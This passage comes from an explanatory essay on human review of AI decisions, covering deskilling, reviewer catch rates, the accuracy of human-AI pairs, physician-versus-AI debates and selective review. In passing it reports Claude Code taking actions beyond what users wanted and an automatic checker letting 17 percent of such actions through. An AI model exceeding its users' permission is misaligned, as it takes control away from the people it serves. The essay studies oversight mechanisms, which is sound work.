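Reviewers' catch rate may also fall over months or years. Bainbridge reported a worry that the first people to supervise an automated plant were relying on skills they had learned by running it manually, which later supervisors would never acquire. The equivalent worry about AI is deskilling, in which people lose the ability to do or judge a task after a machine takes it over.

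In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to spot adenomas in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

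Before they started using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, on days without AI, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. Allowing for chance, the true drop could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from that of everything else that changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the new patients may have differed from the old ones. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the drop remained. But they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking at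 the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which might have shown whether the doctors were hurrying.

The results from the days with AI make the study harder to interpret. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also less than the 28.4 percent they had found without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials generally find that such tools raise detection. The rate could have fallen because the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were in a hurry, or because the doctors had lost skill and the AI only partly made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues favour the loss of skill as the explanation, and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom the AI had already made less attentive.

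If the drop is real, "deskilling" may be the wrong name for it, since three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over decades. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who get used to reliable prompts may spend less effort scanning each image and more on other parts of the examination. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it dangerous only if nobody preserves the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials with proper control groups.

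A longer study found no decline. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years, with more than 4,700 matched examinations. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, reports that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas before the AI was introduced improved even when working without it, while weaker ones stayed the same. The research team included developers of the AI system, and none of the doctors were beginners, who might be most affected by a missed chance to learn.

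These studies don't settle whether experienced doctors lose skill, and they include little about people who learn a job with AI from the start. A clinic can act before better studies are available. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance separately with and without the AI, and scheduling regular periods with the AI off. In the renewal program, physicians could decide a few dozen requests each month without seeing the AI's answer, which would keep them in practice and show whether they were getting worse.

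### What reviewers need

Low catch rates often come from the way an organisation sets up the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four requirements from earlier research on oversight. A reviewer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which exhaustion can take away), and the intention to do the job properly. The EDPS adds practical support, such as training and enough time.

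Public agencies have failed to provide these things even where reviewers formally had the last word. EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland's employment service used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment, staff were supposed to validate the notices. Many processed them without a proper check, under targets that rewarded volume, so their knowledge and formal powers were of little use.

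Faas and colleagues asked four groups of three experts in computer science and psychology to check an AI's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They had a better experience when they looked for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrated on borderline marks. These workshops were about designing software and did not measure how many errors the experts caught. Still, any organisation that expects careful review should calculate how much time its reviewers have for each decision.

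A person who knows the situation can catch errors that technical safeguards miss. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of the automatic check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Employees had refused some of these at the prompt, and others were discovered afterwards. The check let 17 percent through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) may not want the agent to overwrite the project's history. The user knows this, but the check has to infer it. Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

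Training can reduce automation bias. EDPS cites research in which people who saw the system fail during training deferred to it less afterwards. Having reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's can also reduce the bias, because the AI can't influence that answer. This makes each review more expensive because the reviewer does the whole task instead of checking the AI's answer, and the cost may be worthwhile only for serious decisions.

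Planted errors can test reviewers and also keep them alert, by giving them something to find when they are bored. Some airport security scanners occasionally insert a fake image of a weapon or other threat into a bag's X-ray. The screener has to respond and immediately learns whether they missed it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI agent's output in the same way, and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training.

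Bainbridge warned that if a plant makes its automatic controls fail more often to keep operators alert, the operators will stop trusting the controls. Planted errors could similarly make reviewers overrule correct decisions, so an organisation that uses them needs to track wrong overrides too. Telling reviewers straight away which errors were planted, as airport systems do, should limit this effect.

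Planting errors would also supply evidence that is often missing. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) is named for the practice of advertising "a human in the loop" to reassure people, without evidence that the human has any effect. The clinic could mix 100 faulty renewals into its physicians' queue over several months, making sure none reached a pharmacy. If the physicians caught 60, the clinic would know their catch rate to within about ten percentage points, provided the planted errors resembled the AI's real ones.

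## When a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone

A reviewer who catches many errors can still make the results worse by overturning correct answers. The risk is greater when the person and the AI form a judgement together than when the person only approves or rejects the AI's answer. A doctor forms such a joint judgement when weighing an AI's diagnosis against their own reading of the case.

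### The condition for a person to help

Suppose the AI is right with probability a. The person corrects a share c of its errors (the catch rate) and replaces a share f of its correct answers with wrong ones. Together they are right with probability

a + (1 − a) × c − a × f

The person therefore helps only when (1 − a) × c is greater than a × f.

Suppose a person corrects 30 percent of an AI's errors and spoils 5 percent of its correct answers. If the AI gets 75 cases in 100 right, the person corrects 7.5 of the 25 errors and spoils 3.75 of the 75 correct answers, so the pair reaches about 79 percent. If the AI gets 92 right, the same person corrects 2.4 errors and spoils 4.6 correct answers, so the pair falls to about 90 percent. This happens because a better AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. At these rates, the person stops helping once the AI is right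 about 86 percent of the time.

The ratio c/f must exceed the odds that the AI is right, which are 3 to 1 at 75 percent accuracy, 11.5 to 1 at 92 percent and 99 to 1 at 99 percent.

The two rates can change, though. A person who knows that the AI has improved can overrule it less often, and never overruling it would leave its accuracy unchanged. The pair does worse than the AI alone only if the person overrules it when it is right.

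Accuracy can also be misleading because it counts every mistake equally. In the clinic's prescription renewals, an uncaught error cost $5,000 and a wrong override $200. With the AI at 92 percent, the person in the example would catch 24 errors per thousand renewals, saving $120,000, and make 46 wrong overrides, costing $9,200. The person and the AI together would be less accurate than the AI alone, but their mistakes would cost much less. At those costs, and ignoring the reviewer's time, overrides lose more money than they save only when the AI is right more than about 99.3 percent of the time.

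### Experiments that measured the person, the AI and the pair

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary. On average, the pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

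That average combines two opposite results. The pair beat both the person and the AI working alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One group of researchers tested an AI that was 73 percent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People spotted fake reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the bird pictures, people were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent accurate with the AI. To reach 90 percent, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred pictures, or 63 percent. If people corrected 30 percent of the AI's errors on the hotel reviews, they must also have changed about 17 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at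 a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

The analysis compares each pair with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. This is a demanding standard, because an organisation has to choose between them before it knows which will do better. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results provide little evidence about other ways of combining the two. Most of the tasks involved choosing from a fixed set of options. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, the pairs did slightly better than either alone, though that gain could be due to chance.

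The 2024 team's follow-up on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, again found a loss. Across 420 papers, nearly all of them new, pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. There had been some reason to think the losses were disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

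AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this second analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. A bigger limitation is that only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. Most of this research measures whether AI helps people, so it can't show whether adding a person improves on the AI's own results. A company that tests its staff with and without an AI tool, but never tests the tool alone, will have the same gap.

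Pairs did better in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only an association, since those experiments may also have differed from the others in other ways.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

An experiment with chest X-rays shows in more detail how people misuse good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read past cases from Stanford. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's estimated probability of each condition, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The AI saw only the X-ray, yet it was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists.

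Radiologists who saw the AI's estimates moved their own about 18 percent closer to them, but didn't become more accurate on average. The AI's help improved their readings when it was confident that a condition was absent and worsened them when it was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates 4 percent closer to the specialists' verdict.

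Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The first is giving the AI too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI provides independent evidence that should multiply those odds by eight. The odds should then be 2 to 1, a probability of 67 percent. In the model that best fits the data, radiologists give their own reading 88 percent of its proper weight and the AI's evidence only 26 percent (the weights apply to the logarithm of the odds). The radiologist in this example would therefore estimate a probability of about 34 percent.

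Advice made some readings worse because radiologists treated the AI as an independent second opinion, when both had read the same X-ray. Underweighting the AI wastes information, but it can't by itself explain the harm, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction. For example, suppose a radiologist suspects a problem after noticing a faint shadow, then sees that the AI puts the chance at 30 percent. Most patients don't have the condition, so 30 percent looks like support. But if the AI usually gives a much higher figure when a problem of this kind is real, 30 percent is a reason for doubt. When the AI's estimate was between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, while a correct calculation would have lowered them.

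The researchers then worked out who should read each case, given the AI's estimate, the $10 cost of a radiologist's reading and the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a miss cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss cost enough, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. Few cases were best read by a radiologist with the AI's help. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) also propose giving some cases to the AI alone and some to the clinician alone. One reason is that they see little evidence that AI improves overall performance when it only supports clinicians.

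The radiologists' readings still contained useful information. A perfect combination of their readings and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86 percent of the radiologists, while the AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent. If radiologists combined the two correctly, the best policy would send them many more cases along with the AI's estimate. Training might therefore change the result, but the experiment didn't test long practice with feedback. The AI was an image classifier from 2019 that gave only probabilities, and Agarwal and colleagues caution that their conclusion may not hold for generative AI, which can discuss a case.

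### Physicians and language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial of physicians making diagnoses with an AI. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. In a secondary analysis, the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 alone.

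A later trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested 92 physicians on treatment and testing decisions. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, discusses both trials alongside a study by McDuff and colleagues, in which doctors and a Google model each listed up to ten possible diagnoses for difficult published cases.

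| Task | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, 6 cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment and testing decisions, 5 cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Correct diagnosis among ten listed, 302 cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In all three, physicians with AI scored higher than physicians without it and lower than the AI alone. The 2-point difference in the first row and the 0.7-point difference between the last two columns of the second row are too small to mean much.

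The gap between 92 and 76 percent can't all be attributed to physicians overruling GPT-4. They had a chatbot to consult rather than a finished answer to accept or reject, and many may never have seen the answer that scored 92. The researchers had written a careful prompt for GPT-4, and Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians might do better if they learned to write such prompts. The scoring also gave points for listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a physician short of time might leave out. With only three runs on six cases, GPT-4's true lead over physicians working without it could be anywhere from 2 to 30 percentage points.

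AI systems have since moved well ahead of GPT-4. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* presented MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose which tests to order. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for general physicians who could use textbooks and search the web. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent.

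The physicians had reference materials but not MAI-DxO, so the study does not test what a physician and the system would achieve together. To match the system's 83 percent accuracy, a physician reviewing its answers would need to correct its errors at nearly five times the rate at which they changed its correct answers to wrong ones. That may be hard for someone who solves 36 percent of the cases alone, though spotting a flaw in a proposed diagnosis can be easier than finding the right one.

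The technology site TechCrunch objected that hospitals usually give cases this hard to specialists or teams, not to generalists working alone, according to a Korean news report (박, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, 2026). The study was also a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

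### The case against human correction

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler et al., *JAMA*, August 2026), the physician and bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue from results like these that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, having physicians correct its errors is likely to make care worse. They argue that generative AI already matches or outperforms physicians at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by the guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians lose skills by relying on it, and they predict that AI will be ready to do some of this work by itself by 2030.

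Two of the four have a financial stake in that future. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and OpenAI. This is a reason to check how they selected their evidence, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Much of that evidence compares AI alone with physicians alone. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of them. It also cites a trial in which diabetes patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

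The claim that human correction makes AI decisions worse rests on Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. The review found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. This suggests that the physician is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the physician does harm. The argument also draws on research on algorithm aversion, which is strongest among highly trained experts, and on a historical parallel with chess. For some years, a human and a computer playing as a team were stronger than a computer alone, but by 2017 they no longer were. In chess, however, the human and the computer both have the whole board to work from, while a physician may know something about the patient that was not included in the AI's input.

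In the interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel said that if an AI were right 99.9 percent of the time, physicians who corrected it would tend to add errors. By the joint-accuracy condition, this is true if the physicians keep overruling the AI as before. In 100,000 decisions, a physician who corrected 30 percent of the errors and wrongly changed 5 percent of the correct answers would fix 30 mistakes and add nearly 5,000. Even at the clinic's prices, the wrong overrides would cost far more than the caught errors saved. To improve accuracy, the physician would have to wrongly change fewer than about one in 3,300 correct answers.

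A physician might avoid doing worse than the AI alone simply by approving nearly everything, as people often do in approval tasks. Such a physician would do little harm or good, and the objection to keeping them would be the cost. The argument that physicians make care worse therefore applies mainly to those who think independently and overrule the AI often, as hospitals usually hope their reviewers will.

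The four authors treat old evidence unevenly. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) reports that they dismiss an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT, yet they rely on GPT-4's 92 percent. This is partly reasonable, because if an old model already beats physicians, a newer one probably will too, while an old model's failure is weak evidence about its successors. But this reasoning applies only to comparisons of AI alone with physicians alone. A newer model might also give better explanations or show more clearly when it is unsure, and so might work better with a physician.

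They also make an exception for radiology, where they think AI has not reliably outperformed physicians and the two work best together. But in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, most of the radiologists were less accurate than the AI, and its help did not improve their accuracy on average.

### The replies

Sumant Ranji, a physician, objects that AI's successes are mostly in measures of process, such as whether a doctor asks the right questions or follows a guideline. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, he draws on decades of efforts to improve hospital quality, in which hospitals often got better at what they measured without making patients healthier. In a recent randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI adviser improved the way clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed as often as before. This is a serious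 problem for anyone who infers better care from better scores, and equally for those who favour physicians with AI, since the trial tested that arrangement.

The reliance on simulated cases adds to the difficulty, because someone has already decided which facts belong in a written case, while a real patient may forget a medicine or describe the wrong symptom. In several of the studies that favour AI, physicians had to interview actors by text chat, which was unfamiliar to them and did not let them examine anyone. Southwick reports the cardiologist Eric Topol's view that AI's superiority in real-world medicine "remains unproven". One study did use records from 76 real emergency patients and found the AI's diagnosis exactly or nearly right in 67.1 percent of cases, compared with 55.3 percent for physicians, but it used only text and did not test physicians working with the AI. Emanuel and colleagues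 accept that most of their evidence is simulated, and say that rules on liability, regulation and payment make real trials difficult.

The American Medical Association disputes the idea that medicine consists of tasks like these. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, its chief executive, John Whyte, said he did not think performing a diagnostic test amounted to practising medicine, and that physicians have to stay in the loop. The association's framework, written with the Digital Medicine Society, makes physicians responsible for balancing risks against each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. For example, one patient might accept dizziness from a blood pressure drug to lower the risk of a stroke, while another who lives alone might fear a fall more. Neither choice is an error, so a test with one correct answer per case can't measure how well a physician does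 this balancing. But an AI can also ask patients what they want, and the framework doesn't show that it would be bad at this.

Robert Wachter, also a physician, predicts in his book *A Giant Leap* that the best care will come from physicians aided by AI, and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". The best support for his prediction is that people and machines make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either physicians or AI systems alone, because human and AI errors partly cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues' perfect combination also beat the AI. These results show that physicians can add something to a strong AI. But hospitals normally keep a human in the loop by letting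 one physician overrule the AI, not by pooling separate diagnoses. Wachter could therefore be right that the best care will involve physicians even if Emanuel is right that the usual way of involving them makes care worse.

### What a trial would have to compare

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as whether a patient is entitled to a human physician, or how many unnecessary appointments are acceptable to prevent one stroke. Trials can't settle those, but they can test whether patients do better with the AI alone or with a physician who can overrule it, and whether training can teach physicians to overrule it well.

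Settling these questions for a particular task, such as managing high blood pressure, would take a trial that randomly assigned real patients to at least four kinds of care: physicians with their usual references, physicians who also have the AI and make the final decision, physicians who have practised with the AI and received feedback on their overrides, and the AI alone, with a way to reach a person in an emergency. All the groups with AI would need to use the same current model. The researchers would compare blood pressure readings, strokes, hospital admissions, side effects and patients' experience of their care. Emanuel and colleagues would be right about that task if patients did best with the AI alone, and Wachter would be right if they did best with the trained physicians.

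A clinic can partly test whether physicians improve on the AI's decisions without leaving any patient to the AI alone. It can save the AI's answer before the physician sees it, then later ask a panel to judge only the cases where the final decision differed, without telling the panel which answer was the AI's. The physician's effect on the number of correct decisions is the number of AI errors corrected minus the number of correct answers changed to wrong ones, so the clinic doesn't need to know the AI's overall accuracy.

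Suppose physicians overrule the AI in 400 of 10,000 renewals. The panel finds that 90 of these overrides corrected an error, 250 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one and 60 made no difference. The physicians have added a net 160 mistakes and lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. At the prices the clinic puts on these errors, they have also prevented $450,000 of losses and caused $50,000. Review and delay cost another $100,000, which leaves the clinic $300,000 better off, so it should keep the physicians for now and investigate why so many of their overrides are wrong. The panel's verdicts are still expert opinions, and the clinic would have to follow the patients to learn whether the overrides made them healthier.

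## Reviewing only some decisions

In selective review, a person checks only some of the AI's renewal decisions, chosen by risk, uncertainty or chance. This works well if most of the AI's errors fall in cases that the clinic can pick out in advance. But the clinic has to choose the cases before anyone has checked the AI's answers, so it relies on signals that can be wrong.

### When the AI should decline to decide

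The simplest signal of which decisions need review is the AI's own uncertainty. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a program that sorts things into categories should decline to answer. His rule assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and a smaller penalty to declining. The program answers if the chance that its best answer is wrong is smaller than the penalty for declining. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for declining is 0.2, so the program answers only when it is more than 80 percent sure.

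An uncaught error costs the clinic $5,000, and a review costs $10 including the delay. If review caught every error, declining would cost 0.002 on Chow's scale, and the AI should release a renewal without review only when its confidence is above 99.8 percent. Review is worth less with the better physician, who catches 60 percent of errors and sometimes overrules correct decisions. The threshold is then the break-even error rate of 0.4 percent, so the AI's confidence has to be above 99.6 percent.

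A threshold that high requires very accurate confidence scores. An AI is well calibrated if, for example, 99 percent of the answers it gives with 99 percent confidence are right. If it reports 99.9 percent confidence on renewals that it gets right only 99 percent of the time, the clinic will release them unread even though their error rate is two and a half times the break-even rate. Jia and colleagues warn that neural networks tend to be overconfident and that researchers don't agree on the best way to calculate a confidence score.

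*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each category. For instance, the clinic could require more confidence for "renew" than for "refuse" if it found the AI more overconfident about renewals.

### What selective review saves

Suppose the AI is least sure about 10 percent of renewals, and those contain 70 percent of its errors. With the better physician and the same costs as before, a thousand decisions work out as follows:

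| Per 1,000 decisions | Least certain 100 | Other 900 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Errors caught if reviewed | 4.2 | 1.8 | 6 |
| Loss avoided | $21,000 | $9,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost of review and delay | $1,000 | $9,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of wrong overrides | $186 | $1,794 | $1,980 |
| Net result of reviewing | gain of $19,814 | loss of $1,794 | gain of $18,020 |

Reviewing only the uncertain tenth of renewals gains about $19.80 per decision, compared with about $18.00 for reviewing all of them. The other 900 renewals have an error rate of 0.33 percent, which is below the break-even rate, so reviewing them costs slightly more than it saves.

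The extra $1.80 is small, but the physician now does a tenth as many reviews. Selective review also makes it worth paying the weaker physician, who catches 13.6 percent of errors. Having that physician review everything lost about $5 per decision, while having them review only the uncertain tenth gains about $3.60.

However, uncaught errors rise from 4 to 5.8 per thousand decisions, because nobody looks for the three errors among the other 900. To bring the number back to 4, the physician would have to catch six of the seven errors in the uncertain group, or 86 percent. With so many fewer cases to read, the physician could spend much longer on each.

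Selective review's financial advantage over full review also disappears unless the uncertain tenth of decisions contains more than about 64 percent of the errors. If it contained 30 percent, selective review would gain only about $7.80 per decision, less than half as much as reviewing everything.

The reviewer may also behave differently when every case is hard. Seeing errors more often might keep a physician alert, but knowing that the AI was unsure might make the physician too suspicious. If the physician wrongly overrode 10 percent of the AI's correct decisions in the uncertain group instead of 1 percent, the gain would fall to about $18.10, and nearly all the advantage over full review would disappear. A physician who never sees routine renewals could also lose a sense of what a normal one looks like.

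### Taking the reviewer's strengths into account

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every case the AI declines, whoever takes it over. But a physician may be no better than the AI at cases that are difficult for the AI. In 2018, Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer, a method that also estimates how likely the person is to be right.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard version. The program is trained on past cases, each with the correct answer and the answer that a human expert gave. It learns to estimate the chance that its own best answer to a new case is right and the chance that the expert would be right. If the expert's chance is at least as high, the program defers and the expert decides. Otherwise the program gives its own answer.

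For example, the AI's confidence in its decision might be 80 percent for a renewal for a patient with a rare kidney disease. If general physicians get such cases right 70 percent of the time, the AI decides the case, or the clinic finds a kidney specialist. If the AI's confidence is 95 percent for another patient but physicians get such cases right 99 percent of the time, the case goes to a physician.

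In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag found a practical way to train such a program by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. Training raises the score of the correct answer for each case, and raises the score of "defer" whenever the expert was right. They proved that the best solution to this training problem also leads to the fewest mistakes by the program and the expert combined.

The standard version assumes the expert is equally reliable all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from about 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. Their version learns how an expert's accuracy usually changes over a session, takes account of whether the expert got recent cases right, and sends fewer cases to someone who is getting tired. In a test on sorting pictures, this raised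 combined accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on whose pattern of accuracy the simulated expert followed. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed real people's answers, though the smallest could have been due to chance. No doctors took part, and the researchers exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

A clinic should be wary of a program that takes cases away from a tired physician, because the physician might have noticed errors in the program's estimates. Shorter shifts would avoid that risk. The method also needs a record of what experts would have decided, and it may work less well when the cases or the experts change. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists further risks, including error rates that differ between groups of people and unclear accountability when a person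 and a model share a decision.

The basic rule also leaves out the cost of the expert's time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds this cost and the cost of making later cases wait. Its program sends a question to an expert only if the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the two combined. As the queue grows, the AI therefore answers questions that it would have sent to an expert on a quieter day. This minimises total cost, but in a clinic a patient's chance of having a physician read the request would depend on how busy the physicians were.

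### Errors that the selection misses

Reviewing only the decisions the AI is uncertain about misses those where it is confidently wrong. A common way to measure confidence is to ask the AI the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. If the patient's summary omits spironolactone, the AI may answer "renew" ten times out of ten, and the renewal goes out without review. A more careful threshold doesn't help, because the answers agree just as much as they would in a safe case.

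Confidence scores can also become unreliable after distribution shift, when the cases a system receives change and past results no longer describe present ones. The clinic might start treating nursing home patients who take many more medicines, for example. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) points out that a model's accuracy can decline in this way without obvious failure, while the usual checks on computer performance look normal.

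A clinic that reviews only uncertain cases may not find out when the AI is wrong about the others. Saketos and colleagues analyse this problem. Nobody checks the answers the program accepts, so it gets no feedback on whether they are right. Suppose the AI is right 99 percent of the time on a certain kind of renewal, which isn't good enough to skip review. The first 50 reviews would still have about a 60 percent chance of finding no errors. If the clinic then stops reviewing that kind, it will never collect the evidence that would correct its mistake. The program that Saketos and colleagues designed starts from a pessimistic estimate and keeps sending cases to experts until it has enough evidence. Mou and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which a system that rarely defers to an expert can't detect that a tired expert has recovered.

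The remedy is to review some cases at random, including those the AI is most confident about. If the clinic handles 10,000 renewals a month and leaves 9,000 unread, it could review a random 200 of the unread ones for about $2,000. At an error rate of 0.33 percent, the sample would usually contain one error or none, too few to estimate the rate well from a single month. But if a change in patients or software raised the rate to 5 percent, the sample would contain about ten errors.

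Random selection alone doesn't make the estimate accurate. A physician who catches 60 percent of errors would report an error rate of 0.2 percent when the true rate was 0.33 percent. For the randomly selected cases, a slower check is worth the cost, with the physician reading the full record and deciding before seeing the AI's answer.

### Stakes and reversibility

Whether to review a decision should depend on how much an error would cost as well as how likely it is. A renewal with a 0.2 percent chance of a $50,000 error has an expected loss of $100, while one with a 1 percent chance of a $500 error has an expected loss of $5. Selecting by uncertainty alone would send the second renewal to the physician and release the first.

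For this reason, Jia and colleagues criticise earlier medical schemes that relied on the AI's confidence. They would also consider how serious the decision is, the patient's history, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and the clinicians. In their example, an AI examines bowel biopsies, of which about 30 to 40 percent are normal. The AI could report some samples by itself when it was confident they were normal, but any abnormal result would go to a pathologist, however confident the AI was. Samples of a kind the AI was not built for would go to a pathologist without any AI answer. The clinic could similarly require a physician for every renewal of a drug where a mistake can be fatal.

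Some decisions can go ahead without review because someone can undo them later. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by AI agents that customers had built on the company's models. About 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. If companies required approval only for irreversible actions, a person would check about eight actions in every thousand. These figures are rough because an AI model classified each action in isolation, and a series of reversible actions can still cause irreversible damage.

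Experienced users of Claude Code are more likely to let it run without approving its actions. Anthropic found that people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for those who had reached 750. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for newer users. They had moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in, which protects them only if they notice a problem while they can still fix it.

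The clinic could give physicians more time by holding a low-risk renewal until the evening and releasing it unless a physician cancelled it. The delay makes almost no difference to a patient who still has a week's pills at home. Like any monitoring list, the list of held renewals protects patients only if somebody reads it.

While an action is on hold, software can find out what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs each of a coding agent's commands in an isolated copy of the workspace and records what changes. A separate AI approver reads a short report of the effects and either keeps the changes or restores the earlier state. Seeing the effects matters because the same command can be harmless in one project and delete the source code in another, depending on the files it refers to. Isolation also matters because restoring a folder doesn't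 recall a password that the program has already sent to someone else.

### An automatic checker in place of the reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode combines several of these methods. It is now the starting mode on every subscription plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

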